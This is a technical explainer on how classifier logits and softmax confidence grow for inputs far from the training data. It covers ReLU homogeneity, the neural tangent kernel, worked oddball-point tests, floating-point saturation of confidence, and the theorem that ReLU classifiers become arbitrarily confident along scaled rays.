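# How neural network output logits extrapolate for inputs far from the training distribution

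## What logits are and what it means to be far from the training data

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them step by step until the function classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly. The trained function outputs one score per class for any input of the right format, so a network trained on handwritten digits also outputs ten scores for a photograph of a horse. This report is about what scores a network gives to inputs unlike its training data, and whether those scores grow as the inputs move further away.

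The question matters in practice because people often use such outputs to decide what to do next. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a network that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images. If the scene is brighter than any training image and the network's output grows with brightness, the arm may receive an extreme voltage.

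### From logits to confidence

Researchers call the raw scores logits. A function called softmax then turns the K logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The confidence of the classifier is the largest of these probabilities. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the largest logit gives a more useful form:

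confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_j))

Here the sum is over all the other classes, and g_j is the logit gap, the largest logit minus the logit of class j. The expression depends on the logits only through these gaps.

| | Logits | Gaps | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 100 added to each | 102, 101, 100 | 1, 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Each multiplied by 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 10, 20 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 |

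Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, proved the general version of the last row, that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 never changes the predicted class and never lowers the confidence. They attributed overconfidence to the length (norm) of the logit vector. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, objected that adding a positive constant to a vector of positive logits also lengthens it without changing any probability. They attributed overconfidence instead to the range, the largest logit minus the smallest. When they adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to new tasks, the norm of the logits fell, the range widened, and the confidence became a worse guide to accuracy.

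The range is the better measure, though not a perfect one. Lowering the last logit in the example from 0 to −10 increases the range from 2 to 12 but raises the confidence only from 0.665 to 0.731, because the gap between the top two logits is still 1. Confidence depends on all the gaps between the top logit and the others, but mostly on the smallest.

Logits can grow with distance from the training data while the confidence stays the same. Suppose the three logits at distance t are t + 2, t + 1 and t. All of them grow without limit, but the confidence stays at 0.665 because the differences between them are constant. If instead the gap between the largest logit and the runner-up grows like ct for some positive number c, the probability left for the other classes shrinks roughly like exp(−ct), and quite modest growth in the gap is enough to bring the confidence close to 1. A result about whether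 logits grow therefore need not settle whether confidence grows, or vice versa.

### Three meanings of "far"

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. Researchers use the term for different situations. Wei and colleagues use it for inputs that may belong to none of the known classes, such as photographs of house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs whose appearance has changed while the rule that assigns the correct label has not, such as a rotated digit. Neither description includes a measure of distance, so studying how logits change with distance requires choosing one, and three are in use.

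The simplest sense of "far" is distance along a ray. The ray starts at the origin (the input in which every number is zero) and consists of the points tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows. For an image, moving along the ray means multiplying every pixel by the same factor. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) gives an example in which the image classifier VGG-16 had a confidence of 0.879 on a photograph multiplied by 0.7, 0.925 on the original and 0.969 on the photograph multiplied by 1.3.

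An image can be scaled up only so far along a ray from the origin, because its pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. If the brightest pixel in a photograph has the value 0.8, multiplying the photograph by anything above 1.25 gives an invalid image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so its distance from the origin is at most √3072, or about 55, which an entirely white image reaches. For this reason, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) note in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that their theorem about unlimited distance does not directly apply to images. Physical measurements, prices or counts may have no such upper limit.

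Distance along a ray is also distance from the origin, which is not the same as distance from the data. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) studies the reverse arrangement, with all training points pushed infinitely far out in one direction and the test point near the origin. Very wide networks of a common type extrapolate in a straight line far from the origin, but Kim derives a quadratic function near the origin in this arrangement. The usual theory of these networks treats all directions alike but not all locations, so moving the data away from the test point is not equivalent to moving the test point away from the data.

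An input can also have an ordinary length but an unfamiliar direction. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph makes it look like noise but leaves its length unchanged, because the pixel values are the same. This is typical in high dimensions. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) note in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that points drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions nearly all have length close to √n. For n = 3072, that is again about 55, with a typical deviation of less than 1. Such points are almost never far out along a ray, however strange they are, so an input's length is a poor guide to whether the network was trained on similar examples.

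The remaining measure is how easily a second classifier can tell the new inputs from the training set. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to do this and averaged the probability it gave to "new" over the new data set. This average, their OOD score for the whole data set, is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the small model separates them perfectly. In *Emergent Linear Separability of Unseen Data Points in Last-Layer Feature Space*, Cha and Lee (2025) instead measure how easily a flat boundary can separate a single test point from the training set. They use the values in the last layer of the network under study, so the distance depends on the network as well as the input.

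Separability works for photographs and text, where a ray has little meaning. But its score levels off near 1, so images ten times brighter than the training set and images a thousand times brighter could score about the same. This makes the score unsuitable for measuring a rate of growth.

Much apparent disagreement about extrapolation comes from mixing up these measures. Hein and colleagues proved that a very common type of classifier becomes arbitrarily confident along almost every ray, while Kang and colleagues found that predictions on real data often move towards a constant as the OOD score rises. Both can hold for the same network because they concern inputs in different regions.

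### Linear, polynomial and constant growth

Along a ray, at least, growth has a precise meaning. An output that approaches a straight line in t grows linearly, one that behaves like t² or t³ grows polynomially, and one that levels off is constant. The growth exponent puts a number on this. Plot the logarithm of the output's magnitude against the logarithm of t, and the exponent is the slope on which the curve settles: 1 for linear growth, 2 for quadratic growth, 0 for a constant other than zero. (If the output tends to zero its logarithm falls without limit, and the exponent has to be replaced by a description of the decay.)

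The exponent can be read from the log-log slope only once that slope has settled. The output 3t + 5 rises from 35 to 305 between t = 10 and t = 100, which gives a slope of 0.94, and over the next factor of ten the slope is 0.99. The output 0.1t + 50 is also linear, but its slope between 10 and 100 is only 0.07, so over that range it looks almost constant. Measuring the exponent therefore requires distances large enough that the starting value no longer matters. Such distances may not exist inside the pixel box, where t can often no more than double.

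Constant outputs arise in networks built from saturating units, which map any number into a fixed interval. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that networks with one input and the saturating functions tanh or sigmoid approach a constant exponentially fast on either side of the training range. Constant logits can still give high confidence. For example, two logits that level off at 20 and 0 give a confidence of almost 1 however much farther the input moves from the training data.

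### ReLU layers and homogeneity

Most results on logit growth concern ReLU networks. A layer in these networks multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies the function max(0, z) to each resulting number z, keeping positive values and turning negative ones into zero. The last layer leaves out the max and outputs the logits.

For a given input, some units are active and the rest output zero. As long as this pattern does not change, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network computes Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend on the pattern. Because a finite number of units has finitely many patterns, the network is piecewise affine, which means that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is a linear function plus a constant on each. An input tv that moves along a ray in direction v as t increases eventually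 stays in one region, where the logits are t·Vv + a. Each logit then changes linearly with t, unless its slope in that direction is zero.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same behavior in terms of the training data. Training points determine where the boundaries between regions lie. Beyond the edge of the data, there are no points to create further boundaries, so the outermost piece continues indefinitely, as an affine function or, with saturating units, as a constant. The network performs the same operation there as on familiar inputs, and its output doesn't show which kind of input it received.

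Homogeneity gives a shorter derivation of the same growth rates. A function is n-homogeneous if multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power n. ReLU is 1-homogeneous, since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). A ReLU network without biases is also 1-homogeneous, so doubling the input exactly doubles every logit, at any distance. If the units square their input instead, each layer doubles the degree, so two such layers give growth like t⁴. Ziomek and colleagues point out that popular smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU and Swish, are not homogeneous near zero but are approximately homogeneous for large inputs, which is where extrapolation takes place.

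With biases, doubling the input no longer exactly doubles the output, though it almost does when the input is large. The function 2·max(0, x − 1) triples from 2 to 6 between x = 2 and x = 4, but goes from 1,998 to 3,998 between x = 1,000 and x = 2,000. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* overlooked this and concluded that a larger input always produces higher confidence, which is too strong. A network with two logits, t and 5, where t is the distance along a ray from the origin, is a counterexample. Its confidence is 0.993 in the second class at t = 0, falls to 0.5 at t = 5, where the classes are tied, and rises to 0.993 in the first class at t = 10. Homogeneity describes the network's behaviour far along the ray but can be quite misleading closer to the origin.

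### The neural tangent kernel

A network's architecture determines the type of growth but not its size or sign, which depend on what the network has learned. The main tool for connecting architecture to what a network learns is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. A kernel takes two inputs and returns a number for their similarity. The NTK measures similarity by how much training on one input changes the network's output for the other.

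Suppose that the network outputs f(x_i) for a training point x_i whose target is y_i, and that the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The step also changes the output at every other input x, by approximately

−η · (f(x_i) − y_i) · K(x, x_i)

where η is the size of the step. The quantity K(x, x_i) is the NTK: for each parameter, multiply the sensitivity of f(x) to that parameter by the sensitivity of f(x_i), and add up the products. A large value means that correcting the output at x_i also moves the output at x a good deal.

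In an ordinary network, K depends on the random initial parameters and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both effects vanish as the layers become infinitely wide. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) explains that each weight then moves by a vanishingly small amount, though all the weights together still change the output. The "linear" in the title means linear in the parameters, so the network can still be a nonlinear function of its input.

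With K fixed, the result of training has a closed formula. Write X for the training inputs and y for their targets. After training to convergence with squared loss, the expected output, averaged over random initialisations, is

f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y

The last two factors contain only training data. Their product gives one fixed weight a_i per training point, so f(x) = a_1·K(x, x_1) + … + a_N·K(x, x_N), a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the N training points.

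In a made-up case with two training points, each point has similarity 2 to itself and 1 to the other, and the targets are 3 and 0. The weights are then 2 and −1, and the formula returns the targets: 2·2 − 1·1 = 3 at the first point and 2·1 − 1·2 = 0 at the second. A new input with similarities 10 and 6 has the output 2·10 − 1·6 = 14. Further out, where the similarities have doubled to 20 and 12, the output doubles to 28. The weights stay the same, so any growth in the output has to come from the kernel. Large similarities don't always produce a large output, because their contributions can cancel, as they do for an input with similarities 10 and 20, where the output is 0.

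For a classifier, the formula applies to each logit separately, because an infinitely wide network with several outputs behaves like several networks trained independently, as Jacot and colleagues showed. The targets could be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

The formula requires infinite width and very small learning steps. Lee and colleagues give a step-size threshold of 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the training kernel K(X,X). These eigenvalues describe how strongly the kernel stretches different combinations of training points, and the smallest must be above zero for K(X,X) to have an inverse. The formula also gives only the average output over many networks. A single network's output contains an extra term from its random initial parameters, which is zero at the training points and averages out over many networks. In a ReLU network, the initial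 output grows with the length of the input, so individual networks may differ substantially from the average far from the training data.

Lee and colleagues proved their result only for inputs of length at most 1, which excludes points far along a ray. Ziomek and colleagues lifted this restriction by showing that, for any fixed input, a sufficiently wide network meets the conditions of the proof. For a network of given width, the proof still covers only some set of inputs, and a long enough ray may leave that set, so the width has to be taken to infinity before the distance.

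Experiments do not fully close that gap. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on four points of a circle and found that even those with layers only 50 units wide came close to the predicted distribution of outputs. Lee and colleagues compared 100 networks of width 8,192 with the theory on inputs lying between two training images and also found a good match. Both tests used inputs of ordinary length, so they support the formula near the data but provide little evidence about inputs far out along a ray.

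The loss function is a further restriction, perhaps the most serious one for classifiers. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Widening the gaps between the correct class's logit and the others always reduces this loss a little more. Lee and colleagues observed that with cross-entropy some logits keep growing as long as training continues, whereas with squared loss they converge to their targets. A classifier trained with cross-entropy therefore has no final logits for a formula to predict, and the size of its logits at any distance from the training data depends partly on when training stopped.

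## A small network tested with synthetic oddball points

An oddball point is a synthetic input that a researcher places far from all the training data to see what a network outputs there. For a network with one input and one hidden unit, the test takes a few lines of arithmetic.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and all its training inputs lie between −2 and 2. The logit of class A is f(x) = 1 + 2u(x), where u(x) is the output of the hidden unit, and the logit of class B is 0 for every input. The probability of class A is 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x))). The constants 1 and 2 are arbitrary, not learned. The oddball points are x = 10 and x = 100, which are five and fifty times as far from zero as the edge of the training range.

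| Hidden unit u(x) | f(2) | f(10) | f(100) | Growth exponent, 10 to 100 | Confidence at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU: max(0, x − 1) | 3.00 | 19 | 199 | 1.02 | 1 − 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Squared ReLU: max(0, x − 1)² | 3.00 | 163 | 19,603 | 2.08 | 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁷¹ |
| tanh(x − 1) | 2.52 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Bump: exp(−(x − 1)²) | 1.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Normalised: x/√(x² + 1) | 2.79 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

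At x = 2, the edge of the training range, all five versions have confidence between 0.85 and 0.95, and the ReLU and squared ReLU versions give exactly the same logit. At the oddball points, the logit grows linearly in the ReLU version and quadratically in the squared version, and stays constant in the other three.

Those three level off for different reasons. The tanh unit has reached its upper limit of 1. The bump responds only to inputs near x = 1, so it contributes nothing far from there, and f falls back to the constant term, 1. With a constant term of 0, the confidence would have been 0.5, and with 10 it would have been 0.99995. The normalised unit, a much simplified version of layer normalisation, divides the input by roughly its length, which leaves little more than the sign.

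The tanh and normalised versions also approach their common limit of 3 at different speeds. At x = 10, the tanh version is 0.00000006 below the limit, consistent with the exponential convergence that Dakhmouche and Gorji proved for one-input tanh networks. The normalised version is 0.01 below, and this gap shrinks like 1/x².

### Why the exponents are not exactly 1 and 2

For x above 1, the ReLU version is f(x) = 2x − 1. The negative offset keeps the measured exponent slightly above 1, whereas the positive offset in the earlier example, 3t + 5, kept it below 1. The slope of the log-log curve is 2x/(2x − 1), which is 1.05 at x = 10 and 1.005 at x = 100. Between 100 and 1,000, the measured exponents fall to 1.002 for the ReLU and 2.008 for its square.

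Comparing increases in the logit instead of its values removes the offset. With the logit evaluated at t, 2t and 4t, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second increase to the first. For the ReLU version, the logits at 50, 100 and 200 are 99, 199 and 399, so the increases are 100 and 200 and the result is exactly 1. The squared version gives 2.01. If the output is levelling off, the increases shrink and the result is negative, about −2 for the normalised unit.

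### Far points in published experiments

Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, ran a similar test on networks trained to return a number unchanged. They trained 100 small networks for each of many activation functions on numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them on every integer from −1,000 to 1,000. Always answering 0 would have produced an average error of 500. The tanh networks averaged 493.65 and the sigmoid networks 493.15, roughly what one would expect if their outputs levelled off near 7 on one side and −7 on the other. The ReLU networks averaged 83.63, which corresponds to a straight line whose slope is wrong by about 17%. Because this is an average over 100 networks, it doesn't show whether many slopes were slightly wrong or a few were badly wrong.

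In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained networks with 512 hidden units on four simple functions and plotted the median and a 90% band over 21 runs. Outside the training range, the ReLU networks diverged and the tanh networks levelled off. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that tanh networks extrapolated well when the target was also a tanh function, and that extra layers of squaring units produce polynomials of higher degree.

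The hand-made example has only one hidden unit, but a GELU network with many units can grow in both directions. A single GELU unit is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. *Exactness at Inference* fitted a network of 64 GELU units to x² between −3 and 3. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000. Its output grew linearly on both sides because 34 units had positive input weights, which made them nearly linear for large positive x, and 30 had negative weights, which made them nearly linear for large negative x.

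Informal tests of this kind tend to include less detail. In a fast.ai forum thread, *Why ReLU activation cannot fit my toy example*, one commenter queried a tanh network trained on inputs from 1 to 10 at points between 40 and 50, and called the result "not very interesting". Those points are far enough from the training data, but the largest is only 1.25 times the smallest, which is a narrow range for measuring how the output grows.

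### Running the test on a trained network

A network with one input has only two directions to test, but an image classifier has infinitely many. Drawing each coordinate from a standard Gaussian distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length gives a uniformly random direction. *Flat oceans* (2026) uses this method to study what happens when a network's weights move far from their trained values. Its main tests use 128 directions per trained network and reuse each direction at every distance. The same design suits inputs, because reusing directions ensures that a difference between two distances does not come from a change of direction. If none of 128 random directions shows growth, the share of all directions that do is probably below about 2.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials).

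Testing random directions shows typical behaviour but may miss the directions the network responds to most. A 28 by 28 pixel digit image has 784 coordinates, and a random direction typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one pattern chosen in advance. A logit that depends on a single pattern therefore grows about 28 times more slowly along a random ray than along the pattern itself. The growth exponent is eventually the same, but the offset obscures it out to a greater distance along the random ray. *Neural Expansion* (2026) compared random directions with directions computed from the sensitivity of a digit network's last hidden layer to each pixel. The computed directions consistently gave larger values on its measure of how far the network generalises along a ray, and the difference grew during training. A test should include random directions, computed directions and the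 directions of some real training examples.

The ray can start at the origin or at a real input. For a ReLU network, the logits eventually have the same slopes either way, because the starting point matters less as the distance grows. Doubling the distance at each step works well because ten doublings cover a factor of 1,024 and supply the triples t, 2t and 4t for comparing increases.

The test should record every logit at each point, because the largest logit alone doesn't show which class it belongs to or how far it exceeds the others. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) contains an early plot of all ten logits for a piecewise affine network trained on handwritten digits. The input starts as an image of a 4 and moves in a direction chosen to increase the network's error. The logits are visibly piecewise linear and become extreme at large distances, where a wrong class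 has the highest logit over a wide range.

Log-log axes require positive numbers, so these plots usually show the absolute value of each logit or gap, with its sign noted separately. The sign can determine the predicted class. For example, the tanh version of the hand-made network gives f(−10) = −1, so it predicts class B there with a confidence of 0.73. A logit that changes sign along the ray also produces a sharp dip on the log-log plot that is unrelated to its growth rate.

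The procedure then needs repeating on networks trained from different random starting points, because testing only one network can lead to the wrong conclusion about the architecture. *Exactness at Inference* trained 15 GELU networks of various widths, and the outputs of 14 grew on both sides. In the remaining network, all the input weights had become positive, so its output levelled off on the left.

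Ordinary inputs held out from training provide the baseline. In the hand-made example, a logit of 3 at x = 100 is unremarkable because the same network gives 2.52 at x = 2. The ReLU version's logit of 199 at x = 100 is far outside the range it produces on familiar inputs. Held-out inputs also help check that the oddball points are far from the training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of networks that write programs, plots the distance from each test case to its nearest training case. The distances are close to zero for ordinary test cases and much larger for those meant to require extrapolation.

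### Results that mislead

Testing in only one direction can mislead, even with a network this simple. At x = −10 and x = −100, the ReLU version of the hand-made network outputs 1, just as the bump does. Testing only negative inputs would therefore give an exponent of 0 and a confidence of 0.73, which might suggest that the network is safe far from its data. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the line a ReLU network approaches and the constant a tanh network approaches both depend on the direction in which the input moves, so a result along one ray may not hold along another.

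Preprocessing can move the oddball point before it reaches the network. Suppose the software clips every input to the training range, from −2 to 2. Both oddball points then become x = 2, and the ReLU version returns 3.00 and 3.00, the same figures as the tanh version. The test has measured the clipping, not the network. Saving a synthetic image in an ordinary 8-bit file has a similar effect, because the file cannot store values above 255. The remedy is to insert oddball points after the preprocessing, or at least to record what the network actually receives. (If the deployed system always clips its inputs, the clipped result is the relevant one for that system, though it doesn't reveal how the network extrapolates.)

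Rescaling can also change how far out a point is. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (Hsieh, 2020) describes a model of air pollution in Beijing whose inputs included accumulated rainfall. The training maximum was 51.1 mm, and a storm in the test data reached 223.0 mm, 4.36 times as much. The preprocessing mapped the training range to the interval from −1 to 1, which put the storm at 7.73, or 7.73 times as far from the origin as the training maximum.

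Processing a network's outputs can hide how they extrapolate, as happened with the same storm. Hsieh ran the model 200 times, each time averaging 100 networks. Pollution cannot be negative, so he replaced negative predictions with zero. This hid the negative values that most runs had predicted but kept the large positive predictions of other runs. Within a single run, some of the 100 networks gave large positive values and others large negative ones, so averaging can also hide growth. For example, outputs of 1,000 and −1,000 from two networks average to 0.

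Plots of confidence also fail because computers round numbers. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) derives when the confidence rounds to exactly 1. With two classes and a gap m, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). In a number format with b significant binary digits, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^(1−b), and adding less than half that step to 1 leaves it at 1. The confidence is therefore exactly 1 once exp(−m) is smaller than 2^(−b), that is, when m exceeds b·ln 2.

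| Number format | Significant binary digits | Gap beyond which confidence is exactly 1 | Reached by the ReLU version at |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | x = 3.3 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | x = 8.8 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | x = 18.9 |

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) found matching thresholds in standard software. With more than two classes, the thresholds apply to the largest logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others. If there are nine other logits, all equal, the required gap therefore grows by ln 9, or about 2.2. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) named the effect Softmax Collapse and studied it as a training problem, because the rounding also removes part of the training signal.

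In float32, the ReLU version and its square both have a confidence of exactly 1 at x = 10 and at x = 100. A plot of confidence would show the same flat line whether the logit gap grew linearly, grew quadratically or stayed at 20. The probability of the losing class stays above 0 at larger gaps, because computers represent numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. It is still 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 10, but it also becomes 0 when the gap passes about 88. Barron and colleagues describe how to compute log-probabilities without adding a tiny number to 1, which preserves the small difference from certainty up to that limit. An oddball test can avoid the problem by subtracting the logits directly.

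Even that subtraction works only if the logits have enough precision. Near 19,600, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 128 apart, so logits of 19,603 and 19,600 both round to 19,584. This erases their true gap of 3, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95. The network has to compute the logits in a finer format from the start, because converting them afterwards does not recover the gap.

Testing over too short a range can also make a bounded output look as if it keeps growing, or the reverse. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the tanh version of the hand-made network rises from 1 to 2.52, an apparent exponent of 1.33, even though it can never exceed 3. In *Exactness at Inference*, a sigmoid network fitted to x² between −3 and 3 levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Its target at the edge of the data was only 9, so it was still climbing just outside the training range. *Prevention is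 Better than Cure* (2020) also fitted very small networks to x². At x = ±2, where the correct value is 4, the ReLU network returned 2.25 and the tanh network 2.5. The tanh network had the larger output at that distance, although only the ReLU network could keep growing.

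## ReLU image classifiers on noise images scaled up without limit

Hein and colleagues proved that, under a weak condition, a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin along almost any ray. This proof establishes what happens in the limit, whereas tests at a few distances cannot rule out a change further out. Hein and colleagues then multiplied noise images by larger and larger factors until trained image classifiers became almost certain of a class.

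In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) called this the only theoretical explanation of such overconfidence they knew of. Hein had the argument for a couple of years before he published it. He told CVPR Daily, the magazine of the 2019 computer vision conference where he and his colleagues presented the work, that he had assumed people already knew it.

### From layers to regions

For a given input x, applying ReLU to a layer has the same effect as multiplying by a matrix of zeros and ones. Let D₁ be the square matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each active unit in the first hidden layer and zeros everywhere else, and let D₂ be the same for the second. The logits of a network with two hidden layers are then

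f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where each W is a layer's weight matrix and each b its biases. Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Vx + a, with

V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

Every further layer adds one more D and one more W to the product.

Inputs with the same active units share the same V and a, and together they form one region. Within a region, the value entering each unit is an affine function of the input, so the condition that the unit is on (or off) restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary. With N hidden units, each region is therefore an intersection of N half-spaces. This makes it convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. There are at most 2^N regions because each unit is either on or off.

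The argument extends beyond fully connected layers to convolutions, average pooling and skip connections, which only multiply by fixed numbers and add. Max pooling selects one of several values, and leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of zero, so both leave the network piecewise affine.

A made-up network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to check by hand. Its hidden units are

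u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) and u₂ = max(0, 3 − x₁)

and its logits are u₁ for class A and 2u₂ for class B. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ = 3 cut the plane into four regions. Along the ray t·(1, 1), only u₂ is active up to t = 1, both units are active between 1 and 3, and from then on only u₁ is.

Every ray eventually enters a region and stays there. There are finitely many regions, and a ray that leaves a convex region cannot return, because the region would then have to contain the stretch in between. The proof doesn't give the distance at which the ray enters its last region, and experiments on simple functions are a better guide to that. Extra depth doesn't change the outcome because, as *Exactness at Inference* points out, it only adds boundaries where there is data.

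### Why the confidence tends to 1

Take an image x and multiply it by t. Once tx is in its last region, the logit of class k is

t·s_k + a_k, where s_k = V_k·x

and V_k is the row of V that belongs to class k, its slope vector. Suppose that class 1 has the largest slope s₁. Its gap to any other class j is then

t·(s₁ − s_j) + (a₁ − a_j)

The first term grows in proportion to t and the second is constant, so every gap eventually becomes positive and keeps growing. Each exp(−gap) in the formula for confidence then shrinks towards zero, and the confidence tends to 1.

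The winning class is the one whose logit has the largest signed slope. If the slopes are −1, −2 and −3, all three logits fall without limit, but the confidence in the first class still tends to 1.

The proof doesn't use training data, labels or a loss function, so it also applies to a network with random weights. Inputs that are scaled up enough are "far from the training data" only because any finite training set is bounded. Training determines only which class comes to dominate along a ray and how quickly.

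Four directions in the made-up network show the theorem at work and two ways in which it can fail:

| Direction | Units active far out | Logit of A | Logit of B | Limit of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | u₁ | 2t − 2 | 0 | 1 (class A) |
| (−1, −1) | u₂ | 0 | 2t + 6 | 1 (class B) |
| (−1, 3) | both | 2t − 2 | 2t + 6 | 0.9997 (class B) |
| (1, −2) | neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the direction (−1, 3), both logits rise with a slope of 2, even though A and B have different slope vectors in that region, (1, 1) and (−2, 0). The theorem allows for such cases by covering "almost any" input. They make up a vanishing share of all directions, but inputs in nearby directions can need a very large t to get close to the limit. In the direction (−1, 3.01), class A overtakes class B only at t = 800 and reaches 99.9% confidence at about t = 1,490. So there is no single radius beyond which the network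 is confident everywhere.

### When two classes share a slope vector

The direction (1, −2) violates the theorem's one real condition, that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Both units are off in the region where this direction ends, so V contains only zeros there and the confidence stays at 0.5. One eighth of all directions in the plane end in that region.

Read literally, the condition fails for many ordinary networks, although Hein and colleagues called it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would violate it unless its output was constant anyway. Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden (2022), in *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions*, proved that if the first hidden layer has no more units than the network has inputs, there is always a region where all of those units are off, except for a set of weights with probability zero.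 The network's output is constant in that region. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, describe the region as a cone that extends to infinity when the layer is exactly as wide as its input. A fully connected digit classifier with 784 inputs and 512 units in its first hidden layer also has such a cone.

The conclusion still holds for nearly all inputs, because the cone is usually extremely narrow. Rister and Rubin calculate that a layer of n units with random initial weights, distributed symmetrically around zero, is entirely off at a given input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for 10 units and 10⁻¹⁵⁴ for 512. Grigsby and colleagues derive a similar lower bound from the width of the last hidden layer, so one narrow layer anywhere in the network can matter more than many wide ones. But these probabilities are for random weights,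 and training could widen the cone.

The condition is also stricter than the proof requires, because the result still holds when two classes have equal slopes if a third class is steeper than both. If the two steepest classes share a slope vector, the gap between their logits stays constant and the confidence levels off at a value between 0.5 and 1 that depends on their constant terms.

### Scaling only some of the inputs

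In data other than images, one input may grow while the rest stay in their usual range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. Its network estimates the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and the date of the scan. The unscaled inputs add a fixed amount to each unit in the first layer, like an extra bias, which leaves a smaller ReLU network whose inputs are all scaled.

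The extension needs a stronger condition than the original theorem because two classes can have different slope vectors overall but the same slope with respect to time. For example, a network that ignores the date gives the same confidence for a scan from 2025 as for an otherwise identical one from 2008. Ulmer and Cinà, who also studied the growth of a single input feature, avoided this problem by requiring that V contain no zeros.

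Hoffmann and Klein trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested on later ones. For an ordinary ReLU network, the calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.10 within the training period to 0.52 for 2016–2022 and 0.55 for 2023 onwards. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it. The later test sets contain only 92 and 11 scans. The network's macro-F1 score, a measure of correct classification, also fell from 49% to 6%, so calibration would have worsened even if the confidence had not changed.

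In their simulation, a related network that adapts to each simulated patient's history had an accuracy of 14% and a calibration error of 0.64 outside the training period. Its average confidence was therefore at most 0.78, the sum of the two. The network was far too confident, but its average confidence was still well below the limit of 1.

### Why adjusting the outputs does not help

Temperature scaling, a common way to make a classifier less confident, divides all the logits by a fixed number T before the softmax. This also divides every slope by T, but the largest slope remains the largest, so confidence still approaches 1 as the noise image is scaled up. The image only has to be scaled up further to reach the same confidence.

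In the made-up network, the logit gap along the ray t·(1, 1) is 2t − 2 once t exceeds 3. A confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of 6.9, which occurs at about t = 4.5. With a temperature of T = 10, the same confidence requires an original gap of 69, which occurs at about t = 35.5, eight times as far out. At high temperatures, the distance needed to reach a given confidence is nearly proportional to the temperature. The temperature would have to increase with distance to hold the confidence down.

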